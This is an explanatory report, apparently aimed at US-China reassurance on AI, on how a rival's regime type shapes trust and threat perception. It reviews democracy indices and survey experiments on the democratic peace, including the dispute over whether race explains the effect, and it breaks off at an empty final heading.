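# How a rival's regime type shapes trust and threat perception, and what this means for reassurance between the United States and China on AI

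## What it means to hold a prior about a rival

Regime type is the way a government holds power. Research on trust between states mainly uses the term to distinguish democracies from autocracies. Officials and citizens treat regime type as a clue to what a foreign government wants. They rely on it most when they cannot easily check the facts, as with nuclear programmes and now with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), on which the United States and China are trying to reassure each other. Reassurance here means trying to convince a rival that one does not intend to harm or exploit it.

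In March 2006, American officials treated regime type as a clue to whether India and Iran could be trusted with nuclear technology. Both governments said that their civilian nuclear programmes were peaceful, but the Bush administration wanted to supply India with civilian nuclear technology while pressing Iran to give up much of its own. Nicholas Burns, a senior State Department official, explained the difference partly by the two countries' systems of government. According to The Washington Times (2006), Burns called Iran an "autocratic state" that had hidden its programmes from inspectors for nearly two decades and enjoyed "no trust in the international community". He described India as a peaceful democracy that would open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspection. RFE/RL's *U.S.: Rice Urges Congress To Approve India Nuclear Deal* reports that Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, made the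 same comparison to Congress, calling Iran and North Korea "closed, nondemocratic societies" and India a democracy.

Burns and Rice, however, cited both form of government and past conduct. Iran was an autocracy that had deceived inspectors, while India was a democracy that had, in Rice's telling, a good record. We therefore cannot tell from their speeches how much of the trust came from each. Both officials were also trying to persuade a doubtful Congress to accept an agreement, so the reasons they gave in public may not have been their actual ones.

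### Capability, intention and resolve

Threat perception is a judgment that another state is both able and likely to do harm. In 2006, American officials worried more about Iran than about India, even though India had tested nuclear weapons and Iran had none. The difference must have come largely from what they thought each government intended.

Formal models of trust simplify intentions into two types. A trustworthy state would rather return cooperation than exploit it, while an untrustworthy state would exploit it if it could. Some models call these types benign and hostile. The division captures the main thing a government wants to know before it gives something up, though it is crude, because governments contain factions and a state may be trustworthy toward one partner but not another.

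Trust in a state's intentions is also separate from belief in its resolve, meaning its willingness to endure the losses of a conflict instead of backing down. An observer can think that a democracy has no wish to attack anyone and would probably abandon a war after the first heavy casualties. An observer can also think that a state is both aggressive and resolute. Much of the research on whether democracies are "credible" concerns audience costs, the domestic penalty a leader faces for backing down from a public commitment. Such a penalty may make a threat more believable, but it doesn't show that the leader has benign aims.

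### How one act changes a belief

An observer's prior is the probability they give to the rival being trustworthy before they see a new act. The posterior is that probability after accounting for the act. How far the belief should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the act is from a trustworthy state than from an untrustworthy one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, ties the three together. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 0.8 becomes odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4:

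posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Written out, with T for "trustworthy" and U for "untrustworthy":

P(T | act) / P(U | act) = [P(T) / P(U)] × [P(act | T) / P(act | U)]

The formula comes from applying the ordinary version of Bayes' rule to each type and dividing one result by the other. The overall probability of the act appears in both results and cancels, so the observer needs only the prior and the ratio.

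Suppose a trustworthy government would offer to admit inspectors 60% of the time and an untrustworthy one 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 3. An observer who starts with a 0.8 probability that the government is trustworthy has prior odds of 4. After the government makes the offer, those odds rise to 12, a probability of about 0.92. For an observer who starts at 0.2, the same offer raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of about 0.43. Both have reasoned correctly and agree on the strength of the evidence, but the first now thinks the government is very likely trustworthy, while the second still thinks it is more likely untrustworthy. Whether 0.43 is enough to act on depends on the trust threshold, the lowest probability of trustworthiness at which cooperating is worth the risk.

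A costly signal is an act that an untrustworthy state would be less willing to take than a trustworthy one. A military parade is expensive, but it isn't a costly signal of peaceful intent, because an aggressive government would hold one as readily as a defensive one. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. The same is true of a bare promise. Any government seeking nuclear technology will say that its purposes are peaceful, whether or not they are, so the claim leaves an observer's estimate unchanged. When words are the only evidence, whether the observer believes a government depends on the prior.

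India's offer to admit inspectors was worth more than a promise, but it left eight reactors outside inspection, and a government bent on building more weapons could have accepted that arrangement. RFE/RL reported that Senator Paul Sarbanes complained that the administration wanted approval "before we know what the safeguard arrangements are". In Bayesian terms, the administration was asking senators to rely on their prior about India before they could estimate the likelihood ratio.

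Regime type can enter this calculation in two places. It may lower the prior, so that the observer starts out trusting an autocracy less. It may also change the likelihood ratio, if the observer thinks an autocracy can stage a concession more easily or reverse it in secret. An observer who counts the same suspicion in both places will need far more evidence to be persuaded than one who counts it once. Bayes' rule describes how beliefs should change, and people may not follow it.

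### How scholars classify the United States and China

Studies of real countries need a way to decide which are democracies, and two widely used measures rely on expert judgment. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks specialists on each country to rate features of its political system, such as media censorship and the impartiality of the state administration. Typically five or more experts rate each feature, and V-Dem combines their ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its Electoral Democracy Index covers elections and related freedoms. Its Liberal Democracy Index adds the rule of law, civil liberties, and checks on the executive by courts and legislatures.

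*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) also uses these data to sort countries into four groups. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but they are not free or fair enough to give voters a real choice. An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections. A liberal democracy does too, and also has effective limits on the executive and equality before the law.

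Freedom House, an American non-profit organisation, awards each country up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, then labels it Free, Partly Free or Not Free. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States 81 points (Free) and China 9 (Not Free).

| Measure, for 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.57 (51st of 179) | 0.04 (171st of 179) |
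| V-Dem Electoral Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Category in Nord and colleagues | Electoral democracy | Closed autocracy |
| Freedom House political rights (maximum 40) | 32 | −2 |
| Freedom House civil liberties (maximum 60) | 49 | 11 |

The two countries remain very far apart on every measure, but the American Liberal Democracy score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. According to V-Dem, this was the largest annual drop in American history and about three times the next largest in any country in 2025. The 2025 estimate has a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62, and even the top of that range is well below the 2024 figure. The score fell mainly because of lower ratings for limits on the executive, the rule of law and free expression. Election-specific items contributed little to the drop because experts score them only in election years, so the 2025 figures still describe the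 2024 vote.

Freedom House recorded a smaller decline, lowering its score for the United States from 84 to 81. That is a drop of under 4%, compared with nearly a quarter for V-Dem. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* compares several such ratings. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, calls the United States a "flawed democracy". The Polity Project, an older academic dataset that no longer publishes annual updates, does not classify it as a democracy.

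Expert opinion has also partly recovered since December 31, 2025, the date V-Dem's scores describe. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly asks colleagues to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025 and had risen to 60 by July 2026, according to its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). For comparison, experts in its *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump’s America* (2025) gave an invented strong democracy 92, an invented illiberal democracy 44 and an invented non-democracy 18. The experts were divided in July 2026, when about 55% said that the United States had free and fair elections with moderate checks on those in power, while 41% chose the description "unfair, tilted elections and weak checks".

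Studies of trust need to identify which part of a democracy has weakened. If foreigners trust democracies because elected leaders must answer to legislatures and courts, a loss of executive constraint removes some of the reason for trust, even while elections continue as before. The same loss may matter much less if foreigners trust democracies because they share values with the voters.

The category names also need caution. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators object, in a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues, that the lines between categories are arbitrary because they divide a continuous scale. India and Iran, which Burns and Rice contrasted in 2006, now both count as electoral autocracies, although India's Liberal Democracy score (0.26) is more than double Iran's (0.10). Anyone who relied on the category alone would miss that contrast.

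A diplomat or survey respondent who calls a state democratic is applying their own label and may not have consulted an index. Americans disagree even about their own country. In March 2026, Pew Research Center found that 24% said American democracy was a good example for other countries to follow, while 68% said it used to be one but had not been in recent years. Foreign governments may disagree even more, and leaders have often disputed who counts as a democracy. A researcher can use an index to learn how a state governs itself, but to learn an observer's prior, they have to find out which label the observer uses and what the observer takes it to imply.

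### The democratic peace

The best-known reason for treating regime type as evidence of intentions is the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely or never fight wars against each other. Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, call it one of the most striking findings in political science. But it applies only to pairs of democracies, and the United States and China are a mixed pair. Democracies do fight non-democracies, so the record does not show that they are peaceful in general, and it gives an autocracy no direct reassurance about a democratic rival.

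*Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* notes that scholars broadly accept the pattern but disagree about its cause. Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and security, argue that democracies have kept the peace because they were allies. *A new measure of the democratic peace* describes this argument and tests rival explanations against how warmly people in four Western democracies feel toward other countries.

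We cannot infer what leaders believed about a rival from a list of wars. Two democracies might stay at peace because they trust each other, but also because they face a common enemy or because neither could win a war. Leaders in one might privately distrust the other and still avoid war because they think it would do too much damage. Similarly, the outbreak of a war does not show that distrust of the enemy's regime caused it, since both sides may have wanted the same territory. A dataset that records only whether a war occurred would therefore code cases the same way even when the leaders' priors differed.

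The India and Iran case has a similar problem, because the two countries differ in past conduct and much else besides regime type. Tomz and Weeks addressed this with survey experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom. They asked people about military strikes on countries that were identical except that some were democracies and others autocracies, so any difference in the answers had to come from the label.

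## How much regime type changes perceived threat in survey experiments

In the standard experiment, respondents read a short invented scenario, or vignette, about an unnamed country that is building nuclear weapons. Some are randomly assigned to read that the country is a democracy, and the rest read that it is not. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be similar in age, party and general hawkishness. Everyone then answers the same question, usually whether their own country should attack the weapons sites.

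Researchers leave the country unnamed because respondents already know too much about real ones. In an earlier American study about using force against real aggressors, including Iran, Russia and Israel, respondents were least willing to fight the advanced democracies. But Johns and Davies point out in *Democratic Peace or Clash of Civilizations?* (2012) that some other feature of those countries could have produced that pattern.

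Leaving out the country's name only partly solves the problem. In *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments*, which covered Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine, around 20% of respondents thought of a specific country even though the researchers had encouraged them not to. The regime label may also suggest wealth, an alliance or, as Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024) argue in *Separate but Unequal*, race. Random assignment shows that the label changed people's answers, but not which of these associations caused the change.

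### From small samples to national surveys

Mintz and Geva (1993), in *Why Don't Democracies Fight Each Other?*, ran early experiments of this kind with 117 respondents in three groups: American students, non-student adults, and Israeli students. All three groups were more likely to approve of force against a non-democracy than against a democracy, and more likely to call an attack a foreign policy failure if the target was a democracy. Mintz and Geva concluded that democratic leaders have little to gain at home from fighting another democracy. This explanation could hold even if voters felt no safer around democracies, since they could punish a leader for attacking a country they still feared.

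*Democracy and War* (Rousseau 2005) uses statistics, case studies, computer simulations and laboratory work, including an experiment with 141 students. Its main claim is that democracies are less likely to start violence early in a dispute, even against non-democracies. This claim is about how democracies behave, so it bears less directly on how people judge a rival.

Samples this small can detect a large effect but can't estimate its size precisely. With 117 people divided evenly between two versions of a story, the margin of error on the difference in support is about plus or minus 18 percentage points.

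Johns and Davies ran a much larger test in early 2010, with 2,075 Americans and 1,276 Britons. Respondents read a vignette written as a newspaper story, in which their government had told the United Nations that "Country A" was secretly developing nuclear weapons. Their government wanted to bomb the weapons factories. Country A's leader, either a "democratically-elected President" or an "unelected dictator", denied the charge. Johns and Davies also varied whether the country was mainly Christian or mainly Islamic, and what the story said about civilian deaths.

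Among the Americans, 49.4% supported strikes on the dictatorship and 44.7% supported strikes on the democracy, a gap of 4.7 points. Among the British, the figures were 41.0% and 34.7%, a gap of 6.3 points. Religion mattered at least as much. Support for strikes was higher when the target was Islamic rather than Christian, by 7.1 points in the United States and 6.3 in Britain. When Johns and Davies measured support on a seven-point scale instead of as a yes-or-no choice, the regime effect was statistically significant only in Britain.

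Almost all of the British gap came from the Christian countries. 29.3% of Britons supported striking a Christian democracy, while 40% to 42% supported striking a Christian dictatorship, an Islamic democracy or an Islamic dictatorship. The pattern may be a fluke, because it did not appear on the seven-point scale. If it is real, people who already have one reason to be suspicious of a country react little to a second one.

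The story also includes a denial from the foreign leader, which makes it closer to a test of trust than most vignettes. Respondents had to weigh what Johns and Davies call "our government's word against theirs". But Johns and Davies did not ask whether respondents believed the denial, so the lower support for bombing the democracy could mean that they trusted an elected president more, or that they believed neither leader and disliked bombing democracies.

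### The Tomz and Weeks experiments

Tomz and Weeks found larger effects with 762 British and 1,273 American respondents. Respondents read about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons it could launch against any country in the world. Tomz and Weeks listed the country's features, including its regime type, alliances, trade and military power, and varied several of them at random.

Someone who reads only that a country is a democracy may assume that it is an ally or a trading partner, and may be reluctant to attack it for that reason. Tomz and Weeks supplied these extra details, so respondents had less need to guess. They also assigned each feature independently, so democracies were no more likely than autocracies to be allies.

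In Britain, support for a strike was 34.2% when the target country was an autocracy and 20.9% when it was a democracy, a drop of 13.3 points, or nearly two-fifths. In the United States, the drop was about 11.5 points. Tomz and Weeks also interviewed people a second time with the regime type reversed, so they could compare each person's two answers. This removes much of the noise caused by differences in how hawkish people generally are. But some people may remember their earlier answer and try to be consistent, or notice what has changed and guess the purpose of the study.

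Johns and Davies suggest that they found smaller gaps because a newspaper story makes the regime type less conspicuous than a list does. If so, their figures may be the better guide to how people react to actual news, where a country's form of government is one detail among many. Chance may also have contributed, since the 7-point difference between the two British estimates (6.3 and 13.3 points) is within its rough margin of error of 8 points. A reasonable estimate of the label's effect in 2010 is between 5 and 13 points, depending on how prominently people saw it.

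### What happened to perceived threat

Support for a strike measures threat only indirectly, so Tomz and Weeks also asked what respondents expected the country to do. When the country was described as a democracy rather than an autocracy, the expectation that it would build the bomb fell by only about 3 points, while the expectation that it would make nuclear threats fell by 11 to 14 points. The label therefore changed beliefs about intentions much more than beliefs about capability.

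The effect on capability may be small partly because respondents had already read in the vignette that the country was developing nuclear weapons, which left them little to doubt. Regime type could matter more in real disputes, where governments often argue about whether a secret programme exists. The 3-point result is therefore weak evidence that people suspect democracies and autocracies equally of cheating.

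Tomz and Weeks then used mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible causes, to estimate how much of the fall in support came about because people felt less threatened. Threat accounted for about 34% of the effect, and morality, the belief that it would be wrong to attack, accounted for about 15%. For a drop of 11.5 points, that is about 4 points from threat and a little under 2 from morality. Expectations about the cost or failure of the strike contributed little, and neither threat nor morality accounted for roughly half of the effect.

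The simplest version of the calculation multiplies two numbers:

effect through threat = a × b

Here *a* is how much the label lowers perceived threat, and *b* is how much perceived threat raises support for a strike among people who read the same label. Suppose the label lowers the share of people who expect nuclear threats by 12 points, and people who expect such threats are 33 points likelier to support a strike. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.33 gives about 0.04, or 4 points, which is roughly a third of 11.5. (The 33 is invented for the example.)

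Random assignment prevents confounding in *a* but not in *b*, because the experiment did not randomly assign how threatened respondents felt. Hawkish people may be more likely both to see foreign countries as threatening and to support air strikes. If so, part of the link between threat and support comes from hawkishness, and *b* is too large. If the true figure were 20 points instead of 33, the route through threat would account for only 2.4 points, about a fifth of the total. Some people may also decide to support a strike first and then report a threat that justifies it.

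Dividing the effect between threat and morality also requires assuming that neither belief influences the other. This seems doubtful, since many people would think it less wrong to attack a country that they expect to threaten its neighbours. Some of the 15% attributed to morality may therefore be an effect of perceived threat. The fall of 11 to 14 points in expected nuclear threats requires none of these assumptions, because it comes from directly comparing randomly assigned groups. This makes it the more reliable result, and it is also closer to what this literature means by threat perception.

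### Whether the effect travels

Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, repeated the experiment in seven democracies in January and February 2023. (IR stands for international relations.) They chose the countries to differ in region, military spending and length of time as a democracy, and surveyed around 3,000 people in each. They also simplified the vignette so that the unnamed country was never an ally or a major trading partner.

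Respondents rated their support for a strike from 1 to 5. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues worried that people in militarily weak countries might reject a strike whatever the target's regime, which would hide any effect of regime type. So they also asked about joining an international military mission to stop the target from producing nuclear weapons. The paper's supplement, *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, gives the results by country. Negative numbers mean people were less willing to act against a democracy.

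| Respondents' country | Effect on support for a strike | Effect on support for a joint mission | Average support for a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | −0.33 | −0.27 | 3.99 |
| Germany | −0.24 | −0.27 | 2.59 |
| United States | −0.24 | −0.20 | 3.42 |
| Brazil | −0.21 | −0.15 | 3.01 |
| Japan | −0.10 | −0.11 | 2.33 |
| Nigeria | −0.09 | 0.00 | 3.33 |
| India | −0.01 | −0.06 | 3.75 |

The label reduced support for a strike by a statistically significant amount in five of the seven countries, but the effect was not significant in Nigeria or India. The average effect across all seven was −0.18, or about an eighth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers are spread.

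That is less than half of the −0.40 in the original American experiment. The new American estimate, −0.24, is also smaller than the original, though the difference is just within the range that chance could produce. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues designed their study to test the direction of the effect, not to compare its size between countries, so small differences in the table mean little, but the difference between Israel and India is too large to dismiss.

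Bassan-Nygate and colleagues looked for reasons why the label made no difference in India. Over 85% of the Indian respondents found the scenario plausible. Their high support for a strike doesn't seem to explain the result, because support was even higher among Israelis, who reacted most strongly to the label. Indians failed more of the attention checks, but the effect was still only −0.03 among the 824 people who passed the checks in the survey's other experiments.

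Weaker support for democratic norms is a more promising explanation, but it accounts for only a small part of the result. Respondents in India expressed the weakest support for these norms, and across the whole sample, people with weaker support reacted less to the label. The effect was about 0.13 smaller for each point lower on the five-point norms scale, and Indians averaged roughly 0.35 points below the full sample. That difference would shrink an effect of 0.17 to about 0.12, still far from zero.

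Bassan-Nygate and colleagues suspect that the rest has to do with Pakistan, India's rival, which has counted as a democracy for significant parts of its history. Indians may have learned from Pakistan that a democracy can be dangerous. The survey did not ask about this, so it remains a guess. If the guess is right, experience with one rival can override the general association between democracy and peace.

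The sample included only democracies because the theory being tested is about democratic voters. We cannot use the results to predict how Chinese citizens respond to the same label. Other researchers have studied that question.

### Feelings toward real countries

Experiments with invented countries don't show how much regime type matters once people know a country's name and history. In *A new measure of the democratic peace*, Gries and colleagues used 2014 surveys in which 2,108 Americans and 1,000 people each in Britain, France and Germany rated countries on feeling thermometers, from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). They compared each public's average rating of a country with that country's Freedom House score.

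Freedom and warmth were strongly correlated, at 0.85 for Americans and 0.66 or 0.67 for the three European publics, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. When Gries and colleagues controlled for economic and military power, and for distance in the American case, each step up a seven-point freedom scale was associated with ratings about 5.4 degrees warmer among Americans and 3.4 degrees warmer among Western Europeans. That amounts to a difference of about 32 degrees between the bottom and top of the scale for Americans and 20 for Western Europeans. Freedom also remained a significant predictor when they controlled for trade and investment instead.

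These figures look much more impressive than an eighth of a standard deviation because they are based on national averages. Averaging cancels out disagreements between individuals, so the averages can closely match a freedom score even if regime type explains little of any one person's opinion. The comparison also covered only about 25 countries, and the freest of them tend to be friends of the United States for several reasons at once.

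The most serious of those reasons is alliances, which is the realists' explanation. Gries and colleagues controlled for power and trade but not for alliances, and they ask how far strong alliances might account for their findings. The Tomz and Weeks experiment is better evidence here, since it assigned alliances at random and the gap between regimes remained. The thermometer ratings do show that publics' feelings about real states follow a strong pattern, with warmer feelings toward democracies. But we can't infer from them how warmly Americans would feel about China if only its form of government changed.

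### Support for a strike is not trust

None of these studies measured a prior, because none asked respondents how likely the country was to be trustworthy. A respondent could believe that a democracy's government lies constantly and still oppose bombing the country because it would be wrong or because allies would object. A respondent could also think an autocracy quite trustworthy but want to destroy its nuclear sites in case a worse leader takes over.

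We also can't convert a gap in support into a gap in belief. Suppose people support a strike whenever they put the chance of nuclear aggression above 30%. If their estimates are spread evenly between 25% and 35%, a label that lowers every estimate by little more than 1 percentage point reduces support for the strike by 11.5 points. If their estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the label has to lower each one by 11.5 points to have the same effect. The American result in Tomz and Weeks would fit either case, and a government that hopes to reassure a rival would find the second much harder to overcome.

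The expectation of nuclear threats comes closest to a belief about intentions, but it too concerns only one kind of bad behaviour. A state with no intention of nuclear blackmail could still cheat on an agreement. The standard vignette also includes no concession or offer of inspections. It therefore compares how people view democracies and autocracies before either has tried to reassure them, and doesn't test how much such an attempt would change their minds.

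## What people infer from the word democracy

When a study calls a country a democracy without naming it, respondents may also make assumptions about its wealth, location or alliances. Those assumptions may account for part of the effect attributed to its form of government.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, describe the condition that an experiment must meet to rule this out. Two versions of a vignette are information equivalent if the label changes nothing that respondents believe about the country's background. If Z is the label (1 for democracy, 0 for non-democracy) and B is a respondent's beliefs about the background, the condition is:

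B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

Suppose that 40% of respondents assume a democracy is an American ally, 10% assume this of a non-democracy, and people are 20 points less willing to bomb an ally. The label would then lower support for a strike by 0.30 × 20 = 6 points, even if nobody cared how the country was governed. (These numbers are invented, but 6 points is about the gap that Johns and Davies found.)

People who read that a country is a democracy may also assume that it is in Europe or has a particular main religion. These assumptions can distort estimates of whether a rival would seem less threatening under a different form of government, because a new constitution would not change the country's location or religion. They are not a problem for measuring how voters react when a newspaper calls a country a democracy, since that reaction includes everything the word brings to mind.

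### Guessing the rest of the country

Dafoe and colleagues modeled respondents as knowing roughly which features go together in the real world and applying Bayes' rule. They therefore expected the word "democracy" to raise a reader's estimate that the country is European, because democracies are more likely than non-democracies to be in Europe. They expected the same for any other feature correlated with democracy.

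A July 2015 survey tested this with 3,080 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Respondents read a version of the nuclear vignette and answered placebo questions, which are about things the label should not change. The questions covered the country's region, income, religion, race, oil reserves and military spending, and its trade, investment and military ties with the United States. Most asked about the country ten years earlier, so that respondents would not describe the effects of its being a democracy.

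In the basic version, the label changed answers to every question. Respondents thought a democracy was more likely to be rich, mainly Christian, mostly white and an ally of the United States, and less likely to have large oil reserves. Asking them to treat the scenario as general, and not about a specific country, did little to reduce these inferences.

Another version stated the country's alliances, trade and military strength, as the original 2013 experiment had done. This reduced the differences in what people assumed about alliances and trade, but not about region, income, religion, race or oil. Adding details can even strengthen other inferences. If a vignette is set in the Middle East, readers no longer have to guess the region, but they can infer more about religion from the label, because democracy and a Muslim majority are more strongly negatively correlated there than in the world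 as a whole.

Dafoe and colleagues therefore wrote a version in which the form of government depends on luck. A popular president is holding a fragile democracy together when an army officer shoots at the president. In one ending the president dies and the army takes over, while in the other the president survives and the country stays democratic. Whether the shot kills the president is unrelated to the country's wealth or religion, so readers should picture the same country either way. Readers' guesses about the country did become much more alike between the two endings, and the effect of democracy on support for force was slightly larger than in the other versions.

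This is good evidence that the guesses do not explain the whole effect, but the story could create bias if readers sympathise with a president who has survived a shooting. To check, Dafoe and colleagues wrote another story in which a rebel shoots at a dictator, and the country becomes a democracy if the dictator dies. The effect was about the same, even though the survivor was now the dictator. But both stories concern fragile governments that one death could bring down, so the results may reveal little about how people judge a long-established government like China's.

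Respondents who read the word "democracy" also pictured a less democratic country than the researchers intended. *Confounding in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey 2015), an earlier draft of the same paper, converted respondents' descriptions of the country's government to the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10. Among people who had read that the country was a democracy and showed every sign of remaining one, the average was only 3.3, below the 6 at which the "democratic" category starts. The draft suggests that they were picturing a country like Russia or Iraq, since few real democracies build nuclear weapons in defiance of the United States.

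The "democracy" and the "non-democracy" differed by an average of 5.5 points, while a literal reading would imply 8 to 11, so an experiment like this probably understates the effect of a full difference in regime. But the assumptions about wealth and alliances may inflate the result, so we can't tell whether the published gaps are too large or too small.

### Does the word suggest a white population?

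The assumption about race has caused the most controversy. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the word "democracy" leads Americans to picture a mostly white country, and that this picture, more than the form of government, makes them reluctant to attack it. They link this picture to an old belief that white Western societies have a special talent for self-government. They therefore expected the effect to be strongest among ethnocentric people, who think their own culture superior.

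In April 2022, Rathbun and colleagues gave the nuclear vignette to 1,626 American adults. In every version, the country was mainly Christian and was neither an ally nor a major trading partner of the United States. Beyond that, a third of the respondents learned only its regime type, while the rest also read that its population was "predominantly white" or "predominantly non-white". The researchers reasoned that if people already picture democracies as white, describing the country as white should change nothing, but describing it as non-white should weaken the effect of democracy. That autumn they ran a second survey of 2,659 people without the "white" version, to measure the effect of the "non-white" one more precisely.

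The table shows how much the word "democracy" changed support for a strike, which was measured on a scale from 1 to 5, with the 95% margin of error as a range.

| What respondents read about race | April 2022 survey | Autumn 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.31 (−0.59 to −0.03) | −0.56 (−0.75 to −0.37) |
| Predominantly white | −0.31 (−0.61 to −0.01) | Not included |
| Predominantly non-white | −0.19 (−0.48 to 0.09) | −0.31 (−0.50 to −0.12) |

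In the autumn survey, the effect of democracy was 45% smaller when the country was non-white. The label also lowered perceived threat less in that case, and perceived threat matters more for trust than support for a strike does. In April, stating the population's race made no statistically significant difference in the sample as a whole.

Rathbun and colleagues think that two opposite reactions cancelled each other out in April. Among the more ethnocentric half of the sample, the effect of democracy was −0.52 when the vignette did not mention race, and it disappeared when the country was non-white. The less ethnocentric half seemed instead to favour non-white democracies, though this could easily have been chance. This reversal did not recur in the autumn survey, which makes their explanation less convincing.

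Rathbun and colleagues also reanalysed the American data from the 2013 article. The label made no difference among the least ethnocentric respondents but an 18-point difference among the most ethnocentric. According to their supplement, they had to measure ethnocentrism in these data with questions about immigration and affirmative action, so the result may partly reflect conservative politics.

Their last piece of evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Two words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The usual measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between the lists, v and w:

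cosine similarity = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Rathbun and colleagues compared lists of words using embeddings built from Wikipedia, news reports and other English texts. Embeddings represent words as vectors, so a similarity of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Words for democracy had a similarity of 0.389 with the group "white", "western", "caucasian" and "european", and −0.003 with the same four words prefixed by "non-". When the researchers averaged the democracy words with the "non-" words, the similarity between democracy and peace fell by 40%, from 0.43 to 0.26.

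But "western", "european" and "elections" are all common in political news, while "non-caucasian" is a rare word that seldom appears there. The gap may therefore come from the kinds of text that use these words rather than from what people picture when they read "democracy".

### The reply by Tomz and Weeks

Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed these data and reached the opposite conclusion. They start with a diagram of two routes from the word "democracy" to support for a strike. On the racial route, an arrow labelled α runs from the word to the belief that the country is white, and an arrow labelled β runs from that belief to support for a strike. A direct arrow, γ, covers every other reason why the word might matter. In the simplest case, the total effect is:

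total effect = (α × β) + γ

Rathbun and colleagues' argument requires both that the word "democracy" makes people picture a white country and that picturing a white country makes people less willing to attack it. If either effect is zero, the word doesn't change people's willingness to attack through race.

To estimate α, Tomz and Weeks used the 2015 survey by Dafoe and colleagues. About 16% of respondents thought a democracy was likely to be majority white, compared with 6% for a non-democracy. So the word "democracy" shifts people's guesses, but only a small minority guess that a democracy is majority white, even when a question prompts them to think about race.

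Respondents in that survey also described the country in their own words, some before they saw any question about race. Two coders read the answers without knowing which label each person had seen. None of the hundreds of answers mentioned skin colour, and fewer than 1 in 20 used even a word like "Western" or "Middle Eastern". People may think about race without writing it down, and Tomz and Weeks accept that tests of unconscious bias might find something these answers miss.

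When they repeated the word-embedding analysis with the US government's racial categories, the democracy words were this time closer to the Black and Hispanic terms than to the white ones. This list has problems too, since it includes words such as "Haitian" and "Nigerian", which appear in news about those countries' elections. The two analyses mainly show how much the method depends on the choice of words.

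For β, Rathbun and colleagues compared support for striking white and non-white countries in the April 2022 survey. They had predicted, in a plan registered before they collected the data, that people would be less willing to strike a white country. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The averages in the supplement imply it was about 0.16 points in the predicted direction.

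We can use these figures to estimate how much the racial route could contribute. If α is 0.10 (the difference between 16% and 6%) and β is −0.16, their product is −0.016, or about 5% of the total effect of −0.31. For the racial route to explain the whole effect, β would have to be −3.1 on a scale only 4 points long. The calculation is rough, because it combines two different samples and treats a guess of "likely" as a firm belief. But even if α were three times as large, the racial route would account for only about 15% of the effect.

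Tomz and Weeks then checked how much of the effect of democracy remained once respondents knew the country's race. The effect was −0.31 when the vignette did not mention race and −0.25 when it did, averaged over white and non-white countries. The second effect is statistically significant (p = 0.02), so race does not "erase" the effect of democracy, to use Rathbun and colleagues' word. But the 0.06 difference between the two has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.35, which is larger than the entire effect, so the comparison can't rule out a large role for race.

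They also object to how Rathbun and colleagues interpret the "white" version, in which the effect stayed at −0.31. Rathbun and colleagues expected this because people who already picture democracies as white would learn nothing new. But on the same theory, people picture non-democracies as non-white, so learning that a non-democracy is white should surprise them. Describing both countries as white removes the racial difference between them, so the effect of democracy should shrink if race was causing it. The objection is logically sound, though the margins of error here are again wide.

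Rathbun and colleagues' best result comes from the autumn survey, in which the effect of democracy was 0.25 points smaller when respondents read that the country was non-white. This difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the data are compatible with anything from no reduction to a reduction of more than 90%.

Even a clear reduction would have two possible explanations. People might picture a white country when they read "democracy", as the theory says. Or they might not think about race until the vignette mentions it, and then give a non-white democracy less credit for being democratic. Tomz and Weeks point out that the experiment can't distinguish between these. In the second case, race would not explain the results of earlier experiments, which never mentioned it, but a non-white democracy would still benefit less from its form of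 government.

The evidence on ethnocentrism is also weaker than it first appears. Tomz and Weeks tested whether stating the country's race changed the effect of democracy more among ethnocentric respondents, and found a significant difference in only one of three comparisons. They found no significant difference when they measured ethnocentrism with questions about ethnic groups instead of cultures. Someone who agrees that their culture "should be the role model for other cultures" may simply be proud of living in a democracy.

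Rathbun and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but Kim (2026) has since re-examined their word-embedding analysis. Kim criticises the method and proposes a new one, but agrees that the democratic peace effect is racialized. This strengthens the case that English texts link democracy, peace and race, although it does not show that survey respondents make the same link when deciding whether to support a strike. Evidence from respondents suggests that race explains only a small part of the effect.

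### When people know which country it is

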